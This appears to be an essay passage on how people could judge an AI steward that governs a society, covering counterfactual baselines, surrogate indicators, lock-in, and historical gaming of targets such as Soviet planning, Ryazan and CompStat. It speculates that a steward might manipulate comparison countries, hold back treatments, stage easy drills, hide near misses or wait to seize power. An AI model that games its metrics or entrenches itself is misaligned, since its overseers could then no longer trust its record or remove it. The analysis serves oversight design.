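Suppose life expectancy rises by 5 years in the decade after a handover. On the old trend it would have risen by 2, so the steward seems to have added 3 years. But if a human government using the same AI as a tool, to design drugs and read scans, would have achieved a rise of 4.5 years, then 2.5 of the 3 extra years came from the technology and only half a year came from letting the AI rule.

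People deciding whether to hand over power need the half-year figure, though a supporter of handover will probably quote the 3-year one. The 3-year figure uses the old trend as its baseline, and that trend describes a world without advanced AI, which will no longer exist by the time anyone can hand power to such an AI.

The half-year is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one can change it a lot. If the estimate of 4.5 years could be off by a year in either direction, the credit for the handover could be anything from minus half a year to plus one and a half years. Even if the half-year is right, people would have to decide whether it was worth the power they gave up.

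Someone who shares Mowshowitz's doubts about the alternatives could object that a human government with obedient AI tools isn't available either. If companies would otherwise have built a superintelligence that nobody controlled, almost any steward would look good by comparison. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of everyone dying without the handover, and the steward removed that risk. If the average person had 40 years left to live, the steward would deserve credit for 4 years per person, before counting anything else it did. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent would give it credit for 0.4 years. This may be the best argument for a handover, but it depends on a forecast, and we couldn't tell from the steward's record which percentage was right.

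Once a steward has ruled for thirty years, the choice becomes whether to keep it, so people need to know what would happen if they took power back now. If life expectancy would fall by 6 years because human doctors and engineers had lost their skills, the steward would appear to add 6 years. But some of that apparent benefit would come from damage the steward had done by letting those skills lapse.

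### Building a comparison country

The estimate of what the Cuban revolution did to infant mortality came from a synthetic control. To judge a steward in one country, researchers could build one like this:

1. They choose comparison countries that have not handed over power. Suppose that life expectancy is 74 in country A and 80 in country B.
2. They give each country a weight, so that the weighted average matches the steward's country before the handover. If life expectancy there was 76, weights of two-thirds for A and one-third for B give 76. In practice, researchers also match several earlier years and characteristics such as income and schooling.
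3. They keep the weights fixed and follow the mix after the handover. If A rises to 78 and B to 84, the mix rises to 80.
4. They subtract. If life expectancy under the steward has reached 81, the estimated effect is 1 year.
5. They repeat the procedure for each comparison country, pretending that it had handed over power. If the real case has the largest gap of 20 countries, a gap of that rank would come up by chance about one time in 20.

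Venezuela under Hugo Chávez (1999 to 2013) shows how much the choice of comparison can change a verdict. In 2007 the economist Joseph Stiglitz called the country's growth "very impressive", according to the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank. That was fair compared with Venezuela's own past. Income per person had fallen by 22 percent between 1978 and 1998, according to LASA Forum, and the poverty rate had risen from 23 to 57 percent.

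Grier and Maynard (2016), in *The economic consequences of Hugo Chavez*, compared the country with a synthetic Venezuela instead, and found that income per person fell dramatically relative to the control. Poverty, health and inequality all improved under Chávez, but they also improved in the corresponding controls, so Grier and Maynard could not attribute the improvements to his policies.

A later study, *The economic consequences of durable left-populist regimes in Latin America*, applied the method to Venezuela, Nicaragua, Bolivia and Ecuador. These countries were on average over 20 percent poorer than their synthetic controls, with no significant average improvement in equality or infant mortality. Only Ecuador kept pace with its control. Right-wing rulers can lose credit in the same way. Escalante found that Chile's income per person stayed well below that of its synthetic control for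 at least the first fifteen years after Augusto Pinochet's coup, although admirers often cite Chile as proof that a dictator can help an economy.

A synthetic control cannot separate a ruler's effect from the effects of other events at the same time. A strike in 2002 and 2003 crippled Venezuela's oil industry, and the method includes the resulting loss in its estimate of Chávez's effect, whoever was to blame. The weighted average of other countries also has to resemble the country being studied. If the richest and healthiest country were the first to hand power to an AI, no weighted average of the others could match its wealth and health.

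A steward would also affect the comparison countries. If it shared a new cancer drug with them, their life expectancy would rise and the steward would get less credit, even though it had done more good. It would get more credit if it lured away their best doctors.

### How much difference does a ruler make?

Rulers usually leave office for reasons connected with their results, since a recession can lead to an election defeat or a coup. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is largely unrelated to the economy, and Jones and Olken confirmed that earlier growth did not predict them. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

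The variance of the changes in growth across these deaths was 31 percent higher than normal fluctuations would produce if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken calculate that replacing a leader with one who is better by one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average leader and one in the top sixth) raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they could detect no effect for democratic leaders. The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

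These deaths did not make growth systematically better or worse. Jones and Olken (2003) wrote in a draft with the same title that growth improved substantially after autocrats died. In the published analysis, the average improvement was only 0.4 percentage points and did not differ significantly from the average change after the deaths of democratic leaders. The study does show that unconstrained rulers make a large difference to growth, for better or worse. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent afterwards. An AI steward that nobody could overrule would have even fewer constraints than Mao, so a great deal would depend on getting the right one.

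Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, argues that people give successful autocrats far too much credit. Between 1960 and 2008, nine of the ten fastest-growing developing countries were autocracies, but those nine were only about 10 percent of the 89 developing countries under autocratic rule. Another ten had economies that shrank by more than 0.5 percent per person a year. The successes also got more attention, with the New York Times publishing about four times as many articles on a typical successful autocracy as on a typical failed one. To judge how much credit an AI deserved for one flourishing city, we would likewise need to know how many other cities had been run by AI.

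Easterly also finds that growth varies more within an autocrat's time in office than between autocrats. In a large sample that uses Jones and Olken's data, growth typically varied by 5.1 percentage points within terms and 3.3 between leaders. Much of the 3.3 is also luck. When Easterly simulated autocrats who had no effect on growth, their averages still differed by 2.9 points, because a few good or bad years can dominate a short term in office.

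The evidence is less one-sided than this comparison suggests. In a smaller sample that followed the same countries over time, growth varied more between autocrats (6.5 points) than within their terms (5.4), and the simulated figure was only 3.5. Easterly also accepts that leaders have some effect, and calls Jones and Olken's study the most rigorous work in favour of benevolent autocrats. But he argues that the effect is too small and fades too fast to explain a case like Singapore, which grew 3 to 4 points faster than the world average for decades. In Jones and Olken's data, about 65 percent of a country's deviation from average growth disappeared in the five years after a leader's death.

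Even if rulers matter, it is hard to tell which ones did well. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of 650 leaders with a method that education researchers use to judge teachers from noisy test scores. They could distinguish only about 45 from a leader with no effect. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest clear benefit. Assuming that every leader had zero effect gave more accurate results than using each leader's average growth rate. The best estimate shrinks that average by a factor of about six, so a leader whose country grew 3 percentage points faster than its region would get credit for about half a point.

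Life expectancy fluctuates less than economic growth, so luck would distort a steward's health record less than its growth record. A long rule would make the steward harder to judge, however. Easterly and Pennings find that leaders with very long terms are hard to assess because there are too few other leaders of the same country to compare them with, and a permanent steward would have no successor at all. People could imitate Jones and Olken's natural experiment by replacing one AI with another on randomly chosen dates, but they would learn little if both were versions of the same model.

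### What elections may already contribute to health

If a democracy hands power to an AI steward, the baseline includes whatever effect its elections were having on people's health. Some people doubt that this effect is large. After President Paul Kagame won re-election in Rwanda in 2017 with 98.7 percent of the vote, a former health minister argued that the true measure of democracy was "not elections, but education, health, and security for the people". Rwanda's life expectancy had risen by more than ten years since 1996, but the country had received a great deal of foreign aid, and 1996 was two years after a genocide.

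Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, examined this question using data from 170 countries. They built synthetic controls for 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and were still democracies in 2015, using 55 countries that remained autocracies. They excluded deaths from HIV because aid donors had spent heavily on the disease in both groups. Ten years after the transition to democracy, remaining life expectancy at age 15 was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in their controls, or about one year and eight months more for someone who could otherwise expect to live another 55 years.

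Bollyky and colleagues also gave each country a score for "democratic experience", which adds up its V-Dem ratings since 1900 and gives recent years slightly more weight. Democratic experience explained 22 percent of the changes in deaths from heart disease and stroke within countries, while national income explained 12 percent. It explained less than 3 percent of the changes in deaths from HIV, and almost none for diabetes. They think elections push governments to build clinics and enforce road safety laws when no foreign donor is doing it for them. When they removed free and fair elections from the score, its link with deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis and road injuries was no longer statistically significant. Removing free speech or any other component made no such difference. For heart disease, though, the p-value rose only to 0.052, so the link may have weakened only slightly.

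Countries don't become democracies at random, and whatever brought down the old government might also have improved health. Bollyky and colleagues also included only transitions that lasted, which left out countries where democracy soon collapsed and hospitals may have collapsed too. At least four earlier studies found no clear link between democracy and the deaths of infants or young children. And a benevolent steward might build clinics without pressure from voters.

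Still, the study gives a reason not to set the baseline too low. If elections improve adult health, a democracy with AI tools might gain more than the 4.5 years in the worked example, and another half-year would leave the steward with no credit.

### What if an AI acts on the baseline?

AI researchers also have to choose a baseline when they use measures such as relative reachability to penalise an AI for its effects on the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that a badly chosen baseline can make the AI behave absurdly.

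The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. In one example, a robot crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would permanently change the world from its starting state, so the robot takes the dish off the belt. A steward with this baseline would likewise have a reason to stop people from founding new towns or changing their religion.

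An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the outcome with the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt. It takes the vase off, collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the same problem on a larger scale, with an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's annual number of deaths where it would have been.

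A stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing now, given everything it has already done. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back on the belt. However, the robot could put a different vase on the belt without penalty, because by the time that vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by predicting each action's later effects and penalizing them when the robot acts.

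That repair has a drawback, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) illustrate in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* with an AI that goes out shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The AI receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a baseline that discourages an AI from undoing its good work but lets it clean up after itself.

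They also point out that doing nothing can be dangerous, as when an AI is driving a car on a motorway. If a steward that runs the power grid and the hospitals did nothing for a day, thousands of people could die. On a stepwise baseline, the steward would get credit every day for saving them, and the credit would grow as people became less able to manage without the steward.

If several AIs govern together, comparing each with its own inaction can make all of them look harmless. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can correctly calculate that its own inaction would change almost nothing, even if together they change the world. To see their combined effect, people would have to compare the actual world with one in which none of the AIs acted.

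The penalties in these examples give an AI a reason to bring the world closer to the baseline. A strategic steward that wanted credit would have a reason to lower the baseline. It could gain half a year of credit by lengthening lives at home or by quietly letting hospitals in the comparison countries decline.

### Better baselines

The most direct remedy is to hand over power in some regions before others. Suppose a country with twenty provinces chooses ten by lottery to be governed by an AI. Elected governments run the other ten, with the same budget and the same AI as a tool. The difference between the two groups would estimate the half-year in the worked example, without anyone having to guess the 4.5.

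Twenty provinces would probably be too few. If gains in life expectancy differ between provinces by about a year for unrelated reasons, the typical error in comparing two groups of ten is 0.45 years, almost as large as the effect. With a hundred regions in each group, it would be 0.14 years. An AI that governs one province on trial also knows that people can dismiss it, so even a clear success would be weak evidence of how it would govern a world that could not dismiss it.

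Independent teams could also register forecasts before the handover, so that nobody could choose a convenient baseline afterwards. They would publish what they expected under a steward and under human government with AI tools, including how unsure they were. Suppose life expectancy then rose by 8 years under the steward. That would be impressive if the forecast for human government had been a gain of 4 to 5 years. It would prove very little if the forecast had been 2 to 9 years, a range that may better reflect the uncertainty while AI is changing medicine so fast. The forecasts would also become less useful with time, since nobody can say much about how a human government would have handled the fortieth year.

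Finally, researchers who do not depend on the steward for data, models or money could calculate the baseline. They might still disagree badly. In 2026 three economists, Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, estimated that Venezuela's economy would have shrunk about 6 percentage points a year faster without economic sanctions. In *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, Francisco Rodríguez replied that their projections imply an implausible 98 percent fall in GDP. Outsiders can at least check both calculations for mistakes.

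A steward might calculate a better baseline than any of these researchers, so it would be foolish to ignore its estimate altogether. Before relying on that estimate, the researchers could ask the steward to predict next year's deaths in countries it does not govern or influence, and check its accuracy. They could not run this test if it governed every country.

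## Which harms would the data show too late?

Even a perfect baseline would only help people judge effects that have already appeared. A medicine the steward gave every child might cause dementia sixty years later. A flaw in power grid software might do nothing for decades and then kill millions of people in a week. People might also lose the ability to remove the steward, which would hurt nobody until they wanted to remove it. In each case, the steward could have an excellent record when people most needed to act.

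### Predicting slow harms from early results

Medical researchers often can't wait decades to learn whether a treatment works, so they use surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. For example, tumour size can stand in for survival. People judging a steward could likewise test memory at forty instead of waiting to see whether people develop dementia at seventy.

However, a surrogate can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with extra, irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers selected patients whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to either the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3 percent),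 compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports. The drugs had improved the indicator but more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a business could see customers' short-term engagement rise while fewer of them stayed in the long run.

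Without the placebo group, doctors might never have noticed the harm from the heart drugs, because they expect some heart attack survivors to die. A steward that gave everyone the same medicine would leave no such group for comparison.

One way to make surrogates more reliable is to use several at once. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early results into a single forecast. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

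1. In older data that follow people for many years, researchers estimate how strongly each early result predicts the later outcome.
2. In a new experiment, they measure how much a policy changes each early result.
3. They multiply each change by its predictive weight and add up the products.

A steward's school programme might lower blood pressure at age thirty by 4 points and add half a year of schooling. If, in the older data, each point of lower blood pressure went with 0.1 extra years of life and each extra year of schooling with 0.4, the forecast is 4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 extra years of life. People would have this forecast decades before most of the deaths that could confirm it.

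Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The index predicted 6.1 points using only the first eighteen months of Riverside results and weights estimated from three other Californian sites. Projecting the early effect forward unchanged would have given 11.7 points. But with only three months of results, the index predicted 1.1 points.

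The surrogate index also did fairly well at Netflix, according to *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). Of the product changes the index would have approved, 79 percent showed a significant benefit after two months, but the index missed 35 percent of the changes that had such a benefit. But two months is a very short time for judging a government's long-term effects, and Netflix had plenty of data on similar changes.

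Even with a fair experiment, the forecast needs two further assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the policy affects the later outcome only through the early results that researchers measured. This assumption failed for the heart drugs, which killed people in a way that a count of irregular beats didn't capture. The second, comparability, is that the same early results lead to the same later outcome in the new setting as in the older data. For example, an advertiser might learn that people who click on informative adverts often go on to buy, but this pattern might not hold for clickbait, which could attract just as many clicks without selling anything.

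Comparability with the older data would be very hard to defend under an AI steward, because no society in those data has lived under one. A formula based on countries whose rulers needed their citizens might wrongly predict from a steward's excellent schools that people would still have influence in fifty years.

The early results couldn't reveal the error, because Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't be tested with the data the method uses. They also show that if surrogacy or comparability fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any long-term effect, however harmful. For an outcome with limits, such as whether someone is alive at seventy, they can calculate a range of possible effects, but it may be wide.

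Researchers can correct the forecasts as real outcomes arrive. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) examines a method that does this with data from the people who joined an experiment earliest. Under a steward, researchers could check ten-year forecasts in year ten, and if those were wrong, nobody should trust the sixty-year ones. But if a medicine began to cause harm only after fifty years, it would pass every check before then.

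### What thirty years without a catastrophe can prove

A rare catastrophe may have no early symptoms to measure, so people might rely on the fact that it hasn't happened. Statisticians use the rule of three to calculate how much this proves. If something has not happened in n years, its yearly probability is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence.

The rule's upper limit is the yearly risk at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n × p is about 3.

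Thirty years without a catastrophe only show that the risk is below about 10 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, a catastrophe within the next fifty years would be more than 99 percent likely. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true risk might be far lower. But a clean record does little to distinguish a fairly dangerous steward from a much safer one. A steward that runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year has a 74 percent chance of getting through thirty years without one, and a steward that runs a 0.1 percent risk has a 97 percent chance. Thirty clean years therefore favor the safer steward by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Over a century, the more dangerous steward would have a 63 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the safer one less than 10 percent.

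The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. Neither is likely under a steward whose power is growing. If it ran only hospitals for thirty safe years, people would learn very little from those years about the risk in the year it took over the army. The calculation also assumes that someone would survive to record the catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone who checks the record will find none, however high the risk has been.

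People could collect the 3,000 years of data in thirty years by observing a hundred regions, if the regions were independent and the catastrophe was local, such as a dam failure. But if a single steward ran all hundred regions, one flaw could make them all fail on the same day, and the hundred records would provide little more evidence than one.

Human governments can't pass this test either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that 81-year record only rules out a yearly risk above about 4 percent. A supporter of handover can fairly point out that people have lived with that uncertainty for generations. But people also have other evidence about nuclear risk, including the number of warheads and the history of false alarms. They would need similar evidence about a steward, because a clean record would not be enough.

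### The refinery with its best injury rate ever

Managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City had plenty of other evidence but paid attention to the wrong part of it. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge measured only part of the bottom nine feet. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet.

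The refinery's main safety indicator, its injury rate, had a similar limitation. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have different causes from explosions. In July 2004, managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business, but over the two years to 2004, leaks and other escapes of dangerous material had risen from 399 a year to 607. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

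In a business plan dated 15 March 2005, some people at the refinery warned that it would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, a summary for supervisors described the year's safety performance so far as possibly "the best ever".

The injury rate may have been worse than no indicator. Senior executives had considered intervening in Texas City but decided not to because the rate had improved. The government's workplace safety regulator also focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and found 301 egregious violations at the refinery only after the explosion. A steward that halved road deaths could similarly reassure people about its control of nuclear weapons, which road deaths don't measure.

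### When people can no longer change course

After the explosion, BP could still replace its managers and rebuild the unit. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. People could still be alive and prosperous. Handing authority to an AI doesn't by itself cause permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the power to take that authority back.

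Lock-in is a state of society that people can no longer change, or can change only with prohibitive difficulty. No past government has achieved it for long. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could make it possible for lock-in to last millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and their argument has three premises.

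- An institution could preserve its values exactly. It could store whole AI minds that know how to apply those values to new situations, and keep many copies to correct errors. If each of three copies independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong about something, the majority will be wrong only 0.03 percent of the time.
- AI systems could carry out those values faithfully. If experience changed some of them, the institution could restart an original version and ask it to judge difficult cases.
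- An institution with unrivalled economic and military power could defend itself. It could survive natural disasters by spreading out, and it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Past governments fell to invaders, lost their leaders to old age, or faced revolts that their own soldiers joined. A world government run by AI would have no foreign enemies, its rulers wouldn't age, and its soldiers could be machines that shared its goals.

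The second premise is the weakest. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the values its makers intend, and an AI that keeps learning might change its values in ways nobody foresees. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every source of this drift. But they argue that if people never solve the problem and keep building more powerful AI, the likely result is rule by AIs with the wrong values, which would not restore human control.

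Another objection is that thoughtful institutions might all eventually reach similar moral conclusions, wherever they started, and so correct their early mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues accept this possibility, but an institution could prevent it by banning the relevant philosophy. They also stress that they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Most people might refuse to create an institution they could never change. But a worldwide handover to a single steward would provide much of what their argument requires, including unrivalled power.

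Stability can be good, since people might want to protect basic rights for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. A supporter of handover could use this idea to propose a steward that permanently protects people's right to dismiss it. That would be a good answer if people could be sure the steward had this goal and would keep it.

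If people can't be sure, judging a steward by its results makes sense only if they can still correct it after a harm appears in the data. Suppose a harm takes forty years to appear and people need another five to agree on a response. The steward would have to remain removable for at least forty-five years. If people lost the ability to remove it in year thirty, even perfect statistics in year forty would come too late. This is true whether the harm came from a treacherous turn or an honest mistake. Waiting for more information, as in the forest example, is worthwhile only while people can still act on it.

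It may also be hard to tell when the deadline has passed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could gradually make itself more stable, first for decades and then for centuries, with no clear moment when lock-in happened.

### Warnings that come earlier

Safety engineers try to act before a disaster by tracking leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are working. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that refineries have made progress in developing and tracking safety indicators since the explosion. For an AI steward, three leading indicators look useful: near misses, the concentration of critical functions, and the time people would need to resume control.

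A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but didn't. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board classes near misses as lagging indicators because something has already gone wrong, but they still come before the disaster. Counting them could therefore shorten the wait for evidence. If one near miss in a hundred turns into a catastrophe, a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe means about one near miss a year. By the rule of three, three years without a near miss would be enough to show that the risk was below 1 percent. Counting only catastrophes, it would take 300 years without one to show the same thing.

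Nobody would know whether the right number was one in a hundred or one in five until some catastrophes had happened. People also have to report the near misses. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and workers didn't report it. Some employees feared punishment for reporting problems. If a steward ran the monitoring systems, it might be the only one to notice its own near misses. A strategic steward waiting for a safe moment to seize power might not have any near misses.

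Inspectors can measure how concentrated critical functions are before anything goes wrong. If four independent systems each run a quarter of the power grid, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, all four would fail in the same year about once in 100 million years. If they are copies of one AI model with the same flaw, they could all fail together about once in a hundred years. Inspectors would therefore need to find out which systems share a model, a data source or a maintenance team, since systems from four different companies might still have a single point of failure. This measure shows how far a failure would spread, but not how likely it is.

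The time needed to resume human operation gives the most direct warning that people are losing control. In a city whose hospitals have enough fuel for four days, people can safely dismiss the steward if human crews can restart the grid without it in two. If yearly drills show that the restart time has grown to three days, they still have time to train more engineers. Once the restart time reaches six days, dismissing the steward would kill patients, even though nobody has yet gone without electricity. None of these measures would reveal a medicine that causes dementia sixty years later.

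Early warnings also have to lead to action. BP knew about the rising number of leaks, and a survey of its Texas City workers a few months before the explosion found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's managers accepted the findings, but the unit was still running with the same unsafe equipment in March. People could reduce the risk of inaction by deciding in advance what each warning would trigger. For example, a law might return part of the grid to human crews as soon as the restart time exceeded three days, without waiting for anyone to agree that the steward had done something wrong. People would need to pass that law while they could still enforce it.

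## What happened when human institutions were judged by targets?

If a law returned part of the power grid to human crews whenever the restart time exceeded three days, the AI steward would have a reason to keep the recorded time below that limit. It could train more engineers, or it could hold the yearly drill on a mild day, when the grid is easy to restart. Factory directors, police commanders and hospital managers have faced similar choices, and their records show how people game targets and how others catch them.

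The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the problem its best-known statement in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. It resembles Goodhart's law but adds that the activity itself can get worse. In some American police departments, for example, superiors judged officers by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers did not record a complaint until they had solved the crime, which only made the figure false. But burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed, and that damaged justice as well as the figure. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but later researchers have quantified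 several cases.

### Three ways to game a target

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet planning and that also appeared in English health care:

- **Ratchet effects.** Planners base next year's target on this year's result, so managers avoid doing much better than the target.
- **Threshold effects.** Everyone who reaches the target gets the same credit, so those who were doing better can let their work slip.
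- **Output distortion.** Managers reach the target by neglecting things that nobody measures.

An AI steward could have reasons for all three kinds of gaming. If people expected every year to beat the last, it might hold back a new cancer treatment until a year when it had little else to show. Reducing one kind of gaming can also make another worse. Targets based on each manager's past results leave managers less room to let performance fall to a common threshold, but they strengthen the ratchet effect. A single target for everyone does the opposite.

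Some managers falsify the figures. When an organisation reports that it has met a target, it may have done well, neglected something else, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or lied. Bevan and Hood point out that a government often can't tell which of these happened.

### Why Soviet managers hid what they could produce

A Soviet factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point usually lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of salary (Harrison 2010, *Forging Success*). Supplies often arrived late, and planners could raise a target without warning. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s, found that directors protected themselves by keeping secret reserves of materials, equipment and workers.

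Directors also had a reason not to use their reserves in a good year. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tractors and could make 125. If it makes 125, the director gets a bonus, but next year's target may also be 125, and one late delivery of steel would make the factory miss it. If it makes 105 and the target rises to 105, the factory could lose 16 percent of its capacity and still meet the target. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105 percent but never by 125.

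Liberman (1962), in *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, wrote in the party newspaper Pravda that Soviet enterprises' own calculations were usually far below their true potential. He thought managers would reveal their reserves only if they no longer feared that good work would make the following year harder.

Hidden capacity is difficult to detect because the output figures can be accurate. An auditor could count the tractors and confirm that the factory had made 105. To discover that it could have made 20 more, the auditor would have to know the factory's capacity, which the director usually knew best. People would have the same difficulty with a steward whose abilities they didn't understand.

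Nove reported that Soviet factories made sheet steel too heavy and paper too thick because planners measured both by weight. The most famous story about Soviet targets is a more extreme version of this, in which a factory with a target in tons makes a single giant nail. That story comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine Krokodil.

Nobody knows how common outright fraud was. Harrison found only 88 cases that party investigators in Moscow had confirmed between 1943 and 1962, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Where the records show the size of the fraud, it averaged 22 percent of the plan. But former Soviet officials said that small frauds were common and large ones rare. If they were right, the investigators missed almost all of the small ones.

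### The Ryazan meat campaign

The largest known Soviet scandal of this kind began when the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to match American meat production. In January 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan, a farming province near Moscow, promised to supply 150,000 tons of meat that year, up from an official figure of 48,400 in 1958. In December he announced that he had met the target, and newspapers across the country celebrated.

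Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, used party archives to reconstruct where the 150,000 tons had come from:

| What officials counted | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat that Ryazan really supplied | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, even from shops in Moscow | 39,500 |
| Cattle kept on farms for later delivery, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Meat that existed only on false receipts | at least 16,800 |

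The purchases from other places were legal, but they added nothing to the country's food supply. Ryazan's farms ended up almost 350 million roubles in debt and had slaughtered hundreds of thousands of cattle, which made the next target even harder to reach. Larionov had promised 200,000 tons for 1960. He killed himself in September of that year, just before Moscow was due to dismiss him.

Hundreds of people had helped with the fraud, and some had tried to expose it. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev describing the false sales and asking where the meat was. The district party chief called a meeting where 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin, and collected more than 60 signatures on a denial. Evtiukhin backed down. The leadership in Moscow dismissed a warning from another district because about 60 people in that district had signed a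 similar denial.

Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar province whose party chief made equally wild promises but where fraud stayed small. Larionov had protected and promoted the same district leaders in Ryazan for years, and they trusted him enough to lie for him. Kirov's chief dismissed people so often that in 1959 about 40 percent of the leading district party secretaries had held their jobs for a year or less. They had little reason to take risks for him, and Moscow received 5,281 complaints from the province in 1960. Two provinces are too few to be sure that trust made the difference, but it would explain why equal pressure produced so much more fraud in Ryazan.

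### Crime figures in New York and in England and Wales

Police forces collect most of the figures that others use to judge them. Since 1994, commanders in New York have had to answer for crime in their areas at meetings called CompStat. Reported crime fell sharply, and the system spread to other cities.

In 2008 the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York police officers ranked captain or above. Of the 491 who replied, more than 100 said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. Retired officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how many reports were false.

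Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, provided more direct evidence by secretly recording his superiors. The recordings captured them pressing officers to discourage victims from reporting crimes. In October 2009, after he reported the practice, police officers took him from his home to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. An internal police investigation later confirmed that his precinct had deliberately under-reported crime. In 2013 a committee of former federal prosecutors, appointed by the police commissioner, concluded that misclassified reports might have appreciably affected the reported rates of some crimes.

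Yet most of the fall in crime was real, although false reports probably exaggerated it. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with independent records, including the health department's count of murders and insurers' records of stolen cars, and found that both fell together.

In 2013 James Patrick, a London police constable, told a parliamentary committee that his force was under-recording serious crimes. The committee concluded in 2014 that numerical targets encouraged misrecording, and the official statistics regulator withdrew its approval of the police figures. Later that year the police inspectorate for England and Wales compared a sample of the reports that forces had received with the crimes they had recorded. It estimated that forces had failed to record 19 percent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year, including 33 percent of violent offences and 26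 percent of sexual offences.

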